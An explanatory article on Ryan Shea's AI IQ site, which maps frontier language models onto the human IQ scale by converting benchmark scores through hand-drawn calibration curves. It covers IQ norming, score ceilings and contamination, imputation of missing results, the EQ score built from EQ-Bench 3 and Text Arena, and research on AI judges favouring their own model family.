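# AI IQ, Ryan Shea's Human IQ Scale for Frontier AI Models

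## What AI IQ is and what an IQ score means for people

AI IQ is a website that rates AI models on the human IQ scale. Ryan Shea, an engineer and investor, announced it on May 12, 2026, with estimated scores for more than 50 language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, at about 136. Shea calculated the scores by converting results from 12 public tests made for AI models into estimated IQs and averaging them, rather than by giving the models an IQ test.

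Shea is best known as a co-founder of Stacks, a blockchain platform. He also co-founded Voterbase and holds a mechanical engineering degree from Princeton, according to VentureBeat, and he invested early in companies such as OpenSea and Mercury. According to his profile on the startup job site Wellfound, he founded Hiro and was its co-chief executive from 2013 to 2018.

Shea complained that benchmark tables and promotional phrases had become a poor way to understand AI models, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today. He wanted to make it easier to judge which models are worth using. VentureBeat counts at least 14 major companies that sell access to capable models. Each company chooses which test results to publish, often the flattering ones, so a buyer comparing two launch announcements may struggle to find a test that appears in both.

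Shea offers a handful of charts instead. The main one shows where each model falls on the bell curve of human IQ. Another tracks the frontier (the most capable models available at a given time) from October 2023 onward. A third plots IQ against "EQ", an estimate of emotional intelligence, and a fourth plots IQ against the cost of a fixed amount of work on each model.

*AI Benchmarking Site Maps LLMs on a Human IQ Scale* quotes the site's documentation, which calls the IQ scale "an intuitive frame of reference, not a claim of equivalence". That frame only helps readers who know what an IQ score means. For a person, a score of 136 has an exact meaning, though many readers would take it only as "very clever". A person's score also comes from a procedure quite unlike the one that produces an AI model's test result.

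### What a benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to compare AI models. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, describes benchmarks as "meant to be standardized measurements for models' capabilities", but in practice they vary a great deal. Some test whether a model can repair faults in real software, while others are closer to a school exam.

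Humanity's Last Exam, one of the 12 tests Shea used, has 2,500 questions contributed by nearly 1,000 experts, according to the University of Sydney (2026). One question asks for the closed syllables in a piece of Biblical Hebrew, based on recent scholarship about how a medieval tradition pronounced it. The organisers tried every question on the leading models at the time and removed any that a model answered correctly. A model's raw score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly.

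Suppose a model gets 40%. That figure can rank it against other models. It doesn't tell anyone how many people would do as well, and the organisers picked the questions for being hard for AI, which is a different thing from being hard for people. (The difficulty doesn't last, either. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of a firm that tests models, now files the exam under "legacy evaluations".)

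### How a person gets an IQ score

The "Q" stands for quotient, and early in the twentieth century an IQ really was one. Testers worked out a child's mental age from the tasks the child could do, divided it by actual age and multiplied by 100, so that a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Test makers later dropped the division and kept the name. A modern IQ is a rank within a population, and the process that produces it is norming. Lenhard, Lenhard and Gary (2019), in *Continuous norming of psychometric tests*, set out how it goes:

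1. The test makers recruit a sample that matches the population in sex, schooling and whatever else bears on the result. Everyone in the sample takes the same test under the same conditions.
2. For each possible raw score, the test makers work out what share of the sample scored at or below it. That share is the score's percentile.
3. They find the point on a normal curve (the symmetrical bell shape) that has the same share of the area to its left. The point's distance from the middle, in standard deviations, is the z-score, or z. A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average.
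4. They stretch and shift z so that the average comes out at 100 and one standard deviation equals 15 points.

The last step is the whole formula:

IQ = 100 + 15z

If 84% of the sample got 41 or fewer questions right on a hypothetical 60-question test, a score of 41 has a z of 1, because 84% of the area under a normal curve lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the mean. Anyone who later gets 41 right has an IQ of 115.

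Raw scores are often lopsided because a test has a limited number of questions and people cluster at the top or bottom. Step 3 converts the ranks into scores that follow a bell curve, on the assumption that the underlying ability does too. *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting test norms, calls such conversions "distribution shape-enforcing" and notes that they require the distribution of raw scores in the reference population. Shea's method has no counterpart to the first two steps. He designed by hand the curves that turn a benchmark result into an IQ.

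An IQ of 100 is the average for the people in the test's norming sample, so its meaning depends on who they were and when they were tested. Test makers compare children with others of the same age because raw scores climb quickly as children grow. They also repeat the norming periodically because a population's average performance changes over time. Through much of the last century, raw scores rose by about three IQ points a decade. Psychologists call this trend the Flynn effect after James Flynn, one of the first to describe it.

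The formula can also be reversed to find z from an IQ score. For GPT-5.5's 136, z is (136 − 100) / 15, or 2.4, and about 0.8% of people, roughly 1 in 120, score that high or higher. Shea's timeline starts in October 2023 with an older OpenAI model, GPT-4-turbo, at about 75. Its z is −1.67, and about 1 person in 20 scores at or below that level.

| IQ | z | Share of people at or above |
|---|---|---|
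| 75 | −1.67 | 95% |
| 85 | −1 | 84% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 115 | 1 | 16% |
| 130 | 2 | 2.3% (1 in 44) |
| 136 | 2.4 | 0.8% (1 in 122) |
| 145 | 3 | 0.13% (1 in 741) |

Because the score is a rank, its points are not equal units. Moving from 100 to 105 takes someone past about 13% of the population, while moving from 131 to 136 takes them past only about 1%, though they go from being 1 in 52 to 1 in 122. It is also meaningless on this scale to say that someone who scores 136 is 36% more intelligent than average.

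### Why psychologists accept one number for a person

Adding a vocabulary score to a puzzle score makes sense because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others, however different the tests look. The arithmetic alone doesn't justify it, since norming a mixture of chess, singing and long jump scores could also produce a bell curve. The psychologist Charles Spearman found the pattern in mental tests in 1904. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes how John Carroll later went back through more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found it in all of them, including some by researchers who had denied finding it. In each study, a single statistical quantity, the general factor or *g*, accounted for around 40% of the differences in people's performance, sometimes more.

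That 40% is less mysterious with real numbers behind it. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports an analysis of four tests that some 27,000 volunteers in a British health study had taken. One involved completing visual patterns, another pairing symbols with digits at speed, another verbal and numerical problems, and the last joining up a trail of points in order. The correlations between pairs of tests ran from 0.30 to 0.41, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The researchers then fitted a model in which each person's result on each test has two parts:

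test score = loading × *g* + everything particular to that test

A test's loading measures how strongly it correlates with the general factor, *g*. The four tests had loadings of 0.55, 0.63, 0.53 and 0.79 (ignoring a minus sign on the last). Squaring a loading gives the share of the variance in that test's scores that *g* accounts for, which averages 0.40 across the four tests.

The general factor is a real but modest pattern in the data. A correlation of 0.4 between two tests means that results on one account for only 16% of the variance in the other, which makes any single test a weak guide to any other. A score that pools many tests does much better, because the quirks of each tend to cancel out. Deary and colleagues add that when the same people take two quite different batteries of tests, the two general factors correlate highly, so the ranking of people hardly depends on which tests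 the psychologist chose. A pooled score for anything else would need separate evidence that its rankings are this stable.

IQ scores also predict outcomes beyond the test. In the research that Deary and colleagues review, scores at age 11 correlate at up to 0.8 with national exam results at 16. IQ scores also correlate moderately with job performance, and a 15-point advantage in youth is associated with a 20–25% lower risk of various illnesses and of death decades later. These correlations are a large part of why psychologists accept a single score despite the mind's complexity.

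Researchers have not settled what the general factor, *g*, is. The usual view is that people differ in some general capacity, which raises or lowers all their test results. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes a second view, in which *g* is a consequence of test performance, a summary of the results with no single cause behind them. Both views fit the same correlations, so the correlations can't show which is right. Because they are correlations among people, they also can't show whether an AI model that is good at mathematics will be good at anything else.

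*An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* (Schneider and Krüger, 2026) describes a German-language battery, the AID 3, whose developers advise against using an overall IQ at all. They reject the idea that a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. For a child who needs help, they prefer to look at the lowest subtest score and the gap between the lowest and the highest. They supply an overall figure only because institutions keep asking for one.

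### What the number leaves out, and where it gets shaky

Deary and colleagues, who defend the IQ score, write that *g* "might be important, but it is far from being all that matters", and that intelligence tests miss many differences between people, including cognitive ones. *g* accounts for about 40% of the variation in test results. The rest comes from narrower skills such as memory or speed, aptitude for a particular test, and how well someone performs on the day. *7.5 Measures of Intelligence*, a section of OpenStax's free psychology textbook, acknowledges that psychologists still disagree about which skills belong in an IQ test. It also describes how Americans in authority treated the score as a judgment of the whole person, and how this type of testing helped to justify the forced sterilisation of about 65,000 people.

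An IQ is also an estimate, and different tests give different estimates. Schneider and Krüger cite earlier work in which several test batteries agreed well on a group's average IQ but differed significantly for 12 to 38% of its members.

The estimates are worst at the extremes, partly because tests run out of questions. When a child gets everything right, the result can't show how much further the child could have gone. The same happens at the bottom. In the data behind *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms*, between 43% and 83% of participants, depending on the subtest, received the lowest score available, and on one subtest every raw score from 0 to 24 converted to that minimum. Test makers can reduce the problem by adapting the difficulty to the person, as the AID 3 does. When Schneider and Krüger gave both the AID 3 and a conventional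 test to 36 mathematically gifted children, the AID 3 showed a wider gap between a child's best and worst subtests, which is consistent with the conventional test compressing high scores. But the sample was small and made up of volunteers, and most of the IQ measures did not differ significantly between the two tests.

The other reason is that the norming sample includes very few people with scores this high. Lenhard and colleagues illustrate their method with a reading test normed on 200 children in each of seven age groups. In a group of 200, one or two children would be expected to score 136 or above. A percentile based on so few children is close to guesswork, so test makers rely on a curve fitted to the rest of the sample. In their own work, Lenhard and colleagues found that such curves strayed from the data at the upper and lower ends. The leading models on Shea's launch chart scored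 between about 129 and 136, a range where even a proper human sample includes very few people.

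## How benchmark results are turned into an IQ

With no human sample to rank the models against, Shea gets to an IQ in four steps:

1. Collect each model's published scores on a fixed list of benchmarks.
2. Convert each raw score into an IQ value, the implied IQ, by reading it off a curve that Shea drew for that benchmark. This is the benchmark's calibration curve.
3. Average the implied IQs within each group of related benchmarks. Shea calls these groups dimensions.
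4. Average the dimension scores, giving each the same weight. The result is the composite IQ, such as GPT-5.5's 136.

AI IQ had four dimensions at launch, and VentureBeat gives the last step as a formula:

IQ = ¼ (IQ_Abstract + IQ_Math + IQ_Prog + IQ_Acad)

Steps 3 and 4 are simple averaging. Most of the choices people could reasonably dispute are in step 2, though the grouping in step 3 has a consequence that is easy to miss.

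### The twelve tests and what each one counts for

The formula weights the four dimensions equally, but they contain different numbers of tests. Each of the two tests in the abstract dimension therefore counts for 1/8 of the composite, and each of the four mathematics tests counts for 1/16. Each test in the other two dimensions, which have three apiece, counts for 1/12. Six of the descriptions below draw on Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

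| Dimension | Benchmark | What it tests | Share of composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | ARC-AGI-1 | Working out the rule behind a few example grids of coloured squares, then applying it to a new grid | 1/8 (12.5%) |
| Abstract | ARC-AGI-2 | The same kind of puzzle with harder rules | 1/8 (12.5%) |
| Mathematical | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Original problems, from advanced undergraduate level upwards | 1/16 (6.25%) |
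| Mathematical | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level problems, harder than those in Tiers 1–3 | 1/16 (6.25%) |
| Mathematical | AIME | An American school competition with whole-number answers | 1/16 (6.25%) |
| Mathematical | ProofBench | Writing complete proofs, where a correct final answer is not enough | 1/16 (6.25%) |
| Programmatic | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 jobs that a model does by typing commands, such as administering a system or processing data | 1/12 (8.3%) |
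| Programmatic | SWE-bench Verified | Repairing reported faults in real open-source software | 1/12 (8.3%) |
| Programmatic | SciCode | Writing Python programs for scientific calculations | 1/12 (8.3%) |
| Academic | Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-written questions across many subjects | 1/12 (8.3%) |
| Academic | CritPt | 70 research-level physics problems | 1/12 (8.3%) |
| Academic | GPQA Diamond | 198 multiple-choice science questions that experts get right and most non-experts get wrong | 1/12 (8.3%) |

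A model that gains ten points of implied IQ on ARC-AGI-2 gains 1.25 points of composite IQ, while the same gain on FrontierMath Tier 4 adds only about 0.6. If Shea had averaged all twelve tests directly, mathematics would make up a third of the score and the ARC puzzles a sixth, instead of a quarter each. There is a case for grouping the tests first, since otherwise a field would count for more just because people had written more tests in it. But grouping also makes a test's weight depend on how many other tests are in its group, which has little to do with how good the test is.

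The two ARC tests gain the most from this, and the original ARC-AGI is an odd choice for such a heavy weight in an estimate of intelligence. François Chollet, who created it, described it as the most basic test of fluid intelligence (the ability to handle unfamiliar problems) that he could make. In remarks reposted by Willison (2025), he wrote that passing it shows that a system has some of that ability but "says rather little about how intelligent your system is".

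### Which score counts as the published one

The first step takes judgment because a model often has several scores on the same benchmark, depending on how testers run it. Artificial Analysis leaves out the Humanity's Last Exam questions that come with images, which reduces the exam from 2,500 questions to 2,158. On SciCode, it gives models background notes written by scientists and awards credit for each part of a problem. A tester who withheld the notes or gave credit only for whole problems would report a different SciCode score.

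A model's benchmark score can also depend on its settings. GPT-5.5 achieved the 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 reported in *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, which lets it work longer on each puzzle.

According to Artificial Analysis, the organisers used six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to screen out questions for Humanity's Last Exam. The firm discourages comparing these six with other models on the exam, because the selection may have biased it against them. Any chart of progress that includes their scores may therefore slightly exaggerate later improvement.

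### What a calibration curve has to do

Shea couldn't just average the raw percentages, because the same model can score very differently on different tests. ARC Prize, which runs both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in its *Results* table at 53.5% on the first and 10.3% on the second. A sensible pair of curves would convert both scores to roughly the same implied IQ.

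Nor are the steps within a single test equal. Four models from July 2026, later than AI IQ's launch, show this well:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 53.5% | 10.3% |
| Inkling Small (Thinking Machines) | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 94.5% | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 97.5% | 90.4% |

Between the first two models the gap is about 30 percentage points on either test. Between the last two it is 30 points on ARC-AGI-2 but only 3 on ARC-AGI-1, because both models had already solved nearly everything there. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the general pattern: a score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so plotting it against ability gives an S-shape, flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. (On a multiple-choice test the bottom is higher. A model guessing at random on GPQA Diamond,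 with four options per question, would get about 25%.)

The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares measures of AI capability with temperature. Each additional degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, so a small rise in a benchmark score may reflect a large gain in ability, or vice versa. When Shea draws a calibration curve, he is deciding how much ability each rise in score represents.

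Shea also decides where the curve sits on the human scale, meaning which raw score corresponds to an IQ of 100 and which to 130. Results from many models can help determine a curve's shape, as the ARC figures do, but not its position, because they include no human scores. Shea sets the position using his own judgement, and the site calls the results "hand-calibrated difficulty curves".

Shea's judgments are hard for anyone else to check. AI IQ displays the shape of every curve, but VentureBeat reported at launch that Shea had not published the exact transformations or the raw data as open datasets, so an outsider may be unable to reproduce a model's score.

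### Ceilings and contamination

Each curve's highest point, the IQ implied by a perfect raw score, is the benchmark's ceiling. Shea sets lower ceilings for benchmarks he considers easier or more likely to be contaminated, meaning models may have seen the questions or answers during training.

Contamination happens because developers train models on text from the web, where many benchmark tasks appear. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its tasks come from the history of open-source projects, so the original fix is usually public. A model trained on that fix can reproduce it without solving the problem.

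In February 2026, three months before AI IQ's launch, OpenAI stopped evaluating its most capable models on this benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that large models could learn the solutions in training and that many of the tests were faulty. The company's researchers audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions. A model could therefore lose marks for working solutions on about 16% of the whole benchmark. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it is unclear how much of the remaining gap was related to ability.

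To address this, Shea compresses the ceilings of such tests "to limit their influence above 100", according to the site's documentation. VentureBeat describes the ceilings more strongly, as "preventing them from inflating scores above 100". Read literally, this would mean that one of these tests can never push a model past the human average, whereas the site's wording allows it to do so by a limited amount.

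A little arithmetic favours the site's wording. Suppose that AIME, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond all had a ceiling of exactly 100. (That choice of tests is only an illustration.) Together they make up 1/16 + 1/12 + 1/12, or about 23% of the composite. For GPT-5.5 to reach 136 anyway, its other nine tests would have to average almost 147:

(136 − 0.229 × 100) / 0.771 ≈ 146.7

That is possible if the hard tests have very high ceilings. But if the easier tests had somewhat higher ceilings, a model could reach the same 136 with much less extreme results on the other tests.

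A low ceiling can also lower a model's IQ, because the test stays in the average. Suppose GPQA Diamond's ceiling is 110, and a model has a perfect score on it and an implied IQ of 140 on the other eleven tests. Its composite is 137.5, so it loses 2.5 points for a test on which it could not have done better. Every model at that ceiling gets the same 110, so the order at the top hardly changes, but the IQs do. A perfect score on all twelve tests would give the weighted average of the twelve ceilings, so Shea's choices fix the highest IQ any model can get.

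A ceiling protects against contamination only near the top of the range. If a weaker model memorised enough answers to go from 40% to 60%, and both scores were well below the ceiling, it would keep the whole gain, because the curve gives a score of 60% the same IQ whether or not the answers were memorised.

### What happens when a score is missing

Few models have results on every test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the launch announcement for the model that topped AI IQ's first chart, omits SWE-bench Verified from its table of coding results. It reports 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro instead, because OpenAI had by then encouraged the wider community to switch to that test, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* recounts. Anyone collecting scores for GPT‑5.5 had to find a SWE-bench Verified result elsewhere or treat it as missing.

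Skipping missing scores would reward companies for hiding bad ones. A model with 130 in three dimensions and 100 in the fourth has a composite of 122.5. If its developer didn't publish a score for the weak dimension and AI IQ averaged the other three, its composite would be 130.

So the site fills the gaps with estimates, a practice that statisticians call imputation. According to its documentation, the rules run like this:

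- A model needs scores in at least two of the four dimensions, or it gets no IQ at all.
- Where a score is missing, the site first looks to the model's predecessor and uses the older model's score.
- If that doesn't supply one, the site caps the estimate at the lower quartile of a matched group of models. The lower quartile is the value that separates the bottom quarter of a group from the rest, so if a quarter of the matched models have an implied IQ of 108 or less on the missing test, the estimate can be no higher than 108.

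The documentation promises that "missing coverage cannot make a model look better by omission". In exchange, a new model can start too low. Imagine one whose true level is 130 in every dimension, released with results in only the abstract and mathematical ones. Its predecessor had 115 in the other two. The new model enters the chart at

(130 + 130 + 115 + 115) / 4 = 122.5

and climbs to 130 over the following weeks as testers publish the remaining results. A reader watching the chart would see a rise of 7.5 points, though nothing about the model had changed.

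A score borrowed from an older model can be badly out of date. On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash at 60.4% in July 2026 and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 84.6% just over three weeks later. If the newer model's score had been missing, borrowing the older model's would have understated its performance by 24 percentage points.

The rule can also overstate a model's score, despite the promise that it won't. It assumes that a successor is at least as good as the model it replaces, which is usually true. But xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in September 2026, down from Grok 4.6's 67.1% the month before. If nobody had tested Grok 4.7, using the older score would have made it look better than it was. The quartile cap is more reliably pessimistic, but it applies only when there is no predecessor's score to use.

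The minimum of two dimensions is lenient, too. For a model that only just meets it, estimates supply half of the composite.

### A worked example, with invented curves

This example shows the whole calculation using four of GPT-5.5's real raw scores. **Every curve value is invented**, so the result does not indicate GPT-5.5's actual score on the site.

A simple way to draw a curve is to fix a few anchors, each pairing a raw score with an IQ, and join them with straight lines. Suppose that the anchors on either side of GPT-5.5's scores are these:

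| Benchmark | Raw score | Anchor below (invented) | Anchor above (invented) | Implied IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 85.0% | 60% = 115 | 100% = 140 | 130.6 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 51.7% | 40% = 125 | 70% = 145 | 132.8 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 35.4% | 20% = 130 | 50% = 150 | 140.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.7% | 60% = 115 | 90% = 130 | 126.4 |

For ARC-AGI-2, a raw score of 85 is 25 points above the lower anchor, and the anchors are 40 points apart. The implied IQ is therefore 25/40 of the way from 115 to 140:

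115 + (25/40) × 25 = 130.6

The hardest test has the lowest raw score but gives the highest implied IQ, which is the kind of result a calibration curve is meant to produce.

To keep the sum short, let each of the other eight tests have an implied IQ of 120. The dimension scores are then:

- Abstract: (130.6 + 120) / 2 = 125.3
- Mathematical: (132.8 + 140.3 + 120 + 120) / 4 = 128.3
- Programmatic: (126.4 + 120 + 120) / 3 = 122.1
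- Academic: 120

Their average is 123.9, the composite IQ.

If Shea had set a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 to mean an IQ of 150 instead of 140, the implied IQ for a score of 85% would rise from 130.6 to 136.9. Because the test makes up 1/8 of the composite, the composite would rise by only about 0.8, to 124.7, even though ARC-AGI-2 is one of the two most heavily weighted tests. The best argument for averaging so many benchmarks is that it limits how much any single curve can distort the composite.

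The argument depends on the mistakes being unrelated, however. If the implied IQ on each of the twelve tests were typically 10 points out, some too high and some too low at random, the composite would typically be about 3 points out:

10 × √(2 × (1/8)² + 4 × (1/16)² + 6 × (1/12)²) ≈ 3.0

One person drew all twelve curves. If he consistently overrates or underrates how well ordinary people would do on tests like these, every curve will have the same error, and averaging can't remove it. For example, if all twelve were 10 points too high, the composite would also be 10 points too high.

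An error of that kind matters a great deal for the claim that a model sits at 136 on the human scale, but much less for the order of the models, because it moves them up or down together. The steepness of the curves can change the order. OpenAI reported 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for GPT-5.5 and 69.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. With the invented anchors above, that difference becomes 6.7 points of implied IQ and about 0.55 points of composite IQ. Raising the upper anchor from 130 to 145 makes the line twice as steep, which doubles GPT-5.5's advantage from this one test to 1.1 points. The two models were about four points apart on AI IQ's launch chart.

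Rankings are more sensitive to the choice of curves when models score close together. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored near 131. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.4 leads by 6 to 11 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and both FrontierMath tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro presumably did better on other tests, unless AI IQ used different results. Even with the same benchmark results, slightly steeper curves for mathematics would put GPT-5.4 ahead, while slightly steeper curves for whatever Gemini does best would put Gemini ahead.

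### The revision of May 2026

The launch formula didn't last long. By May 28, 2026, just over two weeks after Shea announced the site, AI IQ was using 18 benchmarks in five dimensions: fluid abstraction, mathematical, programmatic, critical and agentic. (An agentic task is one that a model carries out over many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a command line.) "Academic" no longer appeared among the names. The composite was still an equal-weight average, now of five scores:

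IQ = ⅕ (IQ_Fluid + IQ_Math + IQ_Prog + IQ_Crit + IQ_Agentic)

Each dimension's share fell from 25% to 20%. When all the scores are present, a test in a dimension with *n* benchmarks now counts for 1/(5*n*) of the composite, which is 10% if the dimension has two tests and 5% if it has four. Because eighteen tests can't be divided evenly among five dimensions, some must still count for more than others.

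Shea had warned that the method would change. The documentation quoted in *AI Benchmarking Site Maps LLMs on a Human IQ Scale* calls it "a living document" because "benchmarks become stale". Updating the method is sensible, but scores from before and after the revision are not strictly comparable. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 140 for abstract reasoning, 130 for mathematics, 130 for programming and 120 for academic work has a composite of 130 under the launch formula. If the first three scores stay the same under the new headings, and the model gets 120 for critical reasoning and 110 for agentic work, its composite falls to 126 only because the set of tests has changed.

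Artificial Analysis also runs a composite, the Intelligence Index, and comparing scores across its versions can be misleading. In January 2026 the firm replaced three tests that the top models had largely mastered, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the new version with 51. GPT-5.5 reached 60 in April. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced another version, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the lead at 58. That is lower than GPT-5.5's score in April, but on ARC-AGI-2, a test that stayed the same, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.3% against GPT-5.5's 85.0%.

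Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside the October version to track models over time on one continuous scale. AI IQ uses the same composite to rank current models and to draw a timeline back to October 2023. After a revision, Shea has to rescore the old models on the new tests to keep the timeline consistent. Testers seldom run new benchmarks on models that few people still use, so a larger share of an older model's score is likely to be estimated.

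## How the EQ score is made

AI IQ's other ability score, the EQ, has only two ingredients. One is EQ-Bench 3, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares how models handle difficult role-played conversations. The other is Text Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Shea converts each result into an implied EQ with a calibration curve, as he does for the IQ benchmarks, and averages the two:

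EQ = ½ (EQ_EQ-Bench + EQ_Arena)

A model needs both results to get an EQ. That is stricter than the rule for the IQ, where estimates can supply half of the composite.

### The two tests

Samuel Paech created EQ-Bench 3. xAI's launch announcement, *Grok 4.1* (2025), describes it as 45 scenarios, most of them three turns long with prompts fixed in advance. The scenarios cover situations such as parenting, relationship trouble and tension at work. According to EQ-Bench's documentation, the model must write what it and the other people are thinking and feeling before it replies. In other tasks, the model reads a transcript and analyzes the people in it.

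The judge then reads two models' transcripts of the same scenario and decides which did better and by how much. By default, the judge is Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older Anthropic model. EQ-Bench's website lists eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight, social dexterity and how well the message suits its audience. The software cuts long transcripts short before the comparison to reduce the advantage of writing more.

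Text Arena is much simpler. A visitor types a prompt, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. The prompt can be about anything, so a vote may compare two bug fixes or two holiday itineraries.

### What an Elo score means

Both tests report Elo scores, a type of rating that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Only the gap between two Elo scores means anything. If *d* is model A's score minus model B's, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

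1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Gap in Elo points | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 300 | 85% |
| 400 | 91% |

A rating gap that sounds large can mean only a small difference in votes. In November 2025, xAI announced that Grok 4.1 led Text Arena by a "commanding margin" of 31 points over the best model from any other company. By the formula, Grok would win about 54 of every 100 votes against that model.

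The top Arena scores have since moved even closer together. The *AI Benchmark Report* (2026), which compiles figures from several leaderboards, lists five models with scores between 1504 and 1510 in June 2026. GPT-5.5 had 1506, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had 1505. A model rated six points above another would win only 50.9% of the votes between them.

VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.7 led AI IQ's launch chart on EQ with a score of about 132, with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 somewhat lower and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the middle of the field. If the Arena ratings in May were similar to those in June, human voters contributed almost nothing to Opus's lead over GPT-5.5, so the lead must have come from EQ-Bench 3, where the judge is another Claude model.

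### The deduction for Anthropic's models

Shea acknowledges in the site's documentation that using Claude as the judge "creates potential scoring bias in favor of Anthropic models". At launch, AI IQ subtracted 200 points from every Anthropic model's EQ-Bench Elo before converting it to an EQ. By May 28, 2026, the deduction had grown to 300. AI IQ doesn't adjust the Arena score, because people cast those votes.

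These are big corrections. After a 200-point deduction, an Anthropic model has to win 76% of its EQ-Bench comparisons with a rival to count as its equal, and after a 300-point deduction it has to win 85%. This amounts to assuming that the judge's bias multiplies Claude's odds of winning by 3.2 in the first case and 5.6 in the second.

How much this deduction lowers an Anthropic model's EQ depends on the steepness of Shea's curve. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 Elo points on EQ-Bench are worth 5 points of implied EQ. The 200-point deduction then lowers the model's implied EQ from EQ-Bench by 10 points, and its final EQ by 5 because EQ-Bench counts for half. Raising the deduction to 300 would lower the final EQ by another 2.5 points, with no change in the model or its transcripts. That could easily change which model ranks first among those with close scores.

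### How much AI judges favour their own kind

It is surprisingly hard to show that an AI judge is biased towards itself. If Claude prefers Claude's answers, they may just be better.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by collecting human ratings. They had nine models answer 596 prompts, and three trained people rated each of the 5,364 answers on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The same nine models then rated the answers too. The researchers fitted an equation that, leaving out some adjustments, looks like this:

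judge's score = judge's leniency + *b* × human score + bonus for its own answers + bonus for its family's answers

Here *b* measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both gave their own answers a bonus, and judges from the Claude and GPT families also favoured other models in their own family. The family bonus is the relevant one for AI IQ because Sonnet 3.7 mostly rates other Claude models. The bonuses were small in absolute terms, but most averages fell between 0.90 and 1, and the self-bias was about as large as the 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

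A second explanation is confusion. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and so may vote for its own mistake without favouritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran experiments from four earlier papers with a control for this. When a judge's own answer was the worse of two, they replaced it with another model's equally poor answer and asked the judge to vote again. Confusion accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

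Some bias remained. On one set of open-ended prompts, the three smallest versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed none, but the three larger ones showed 5, 9 and 12 percentage points. Google's Gemma 2 9B voted for its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, 22.9 points more than for other models' inferior answers. That is nearly a threefold difference in odds, equivalent to about 190 Elo points. However, this figure covers only cases where the judge's own answer was worse, while an Elo rating pools all cases.

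*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) is the best guide to the average over all cases. In its experiment, a judge from each of four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from every pair of families, for 9,312 comparisons in all. Each family's answers came from a different model than its judge, so no judge rated its own answers. The experiment tested whether, for example, Gemma's answers did better with the Gemma judge than with the other three, which holds the quality of the answers fixed. The more obvious method, checking whether the Gemma judge rates Gemma above other families, mostly measures which family is best, and its results in this experiment correlated at 0.95 with the families' ability.

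All four families did better with a judge from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Across the panel, sharing a family with the judge multiplied the odds of winning by 1.31 to 1.35, depending on the statistical controls. An odds ratio *r* corresponds to 400 × log₁₀(*r*) Elo points, so the bias is about 47 to 52 points. That is about a quarter of AI IQ's original deduction and a sixth of the later one.

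That figure may be too low. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the judges reversed their verdict in 55.4% of cases. Each reversal counted as a tie, which hides any family preference in that pair. Among the consistent verdicts the advantage was 21 points, or roughly 150 Elo, which is still less than 200. Awuni and colleagues warn against treating this as a corrected estimate, because dropping the reversals also changes the mix of judges.

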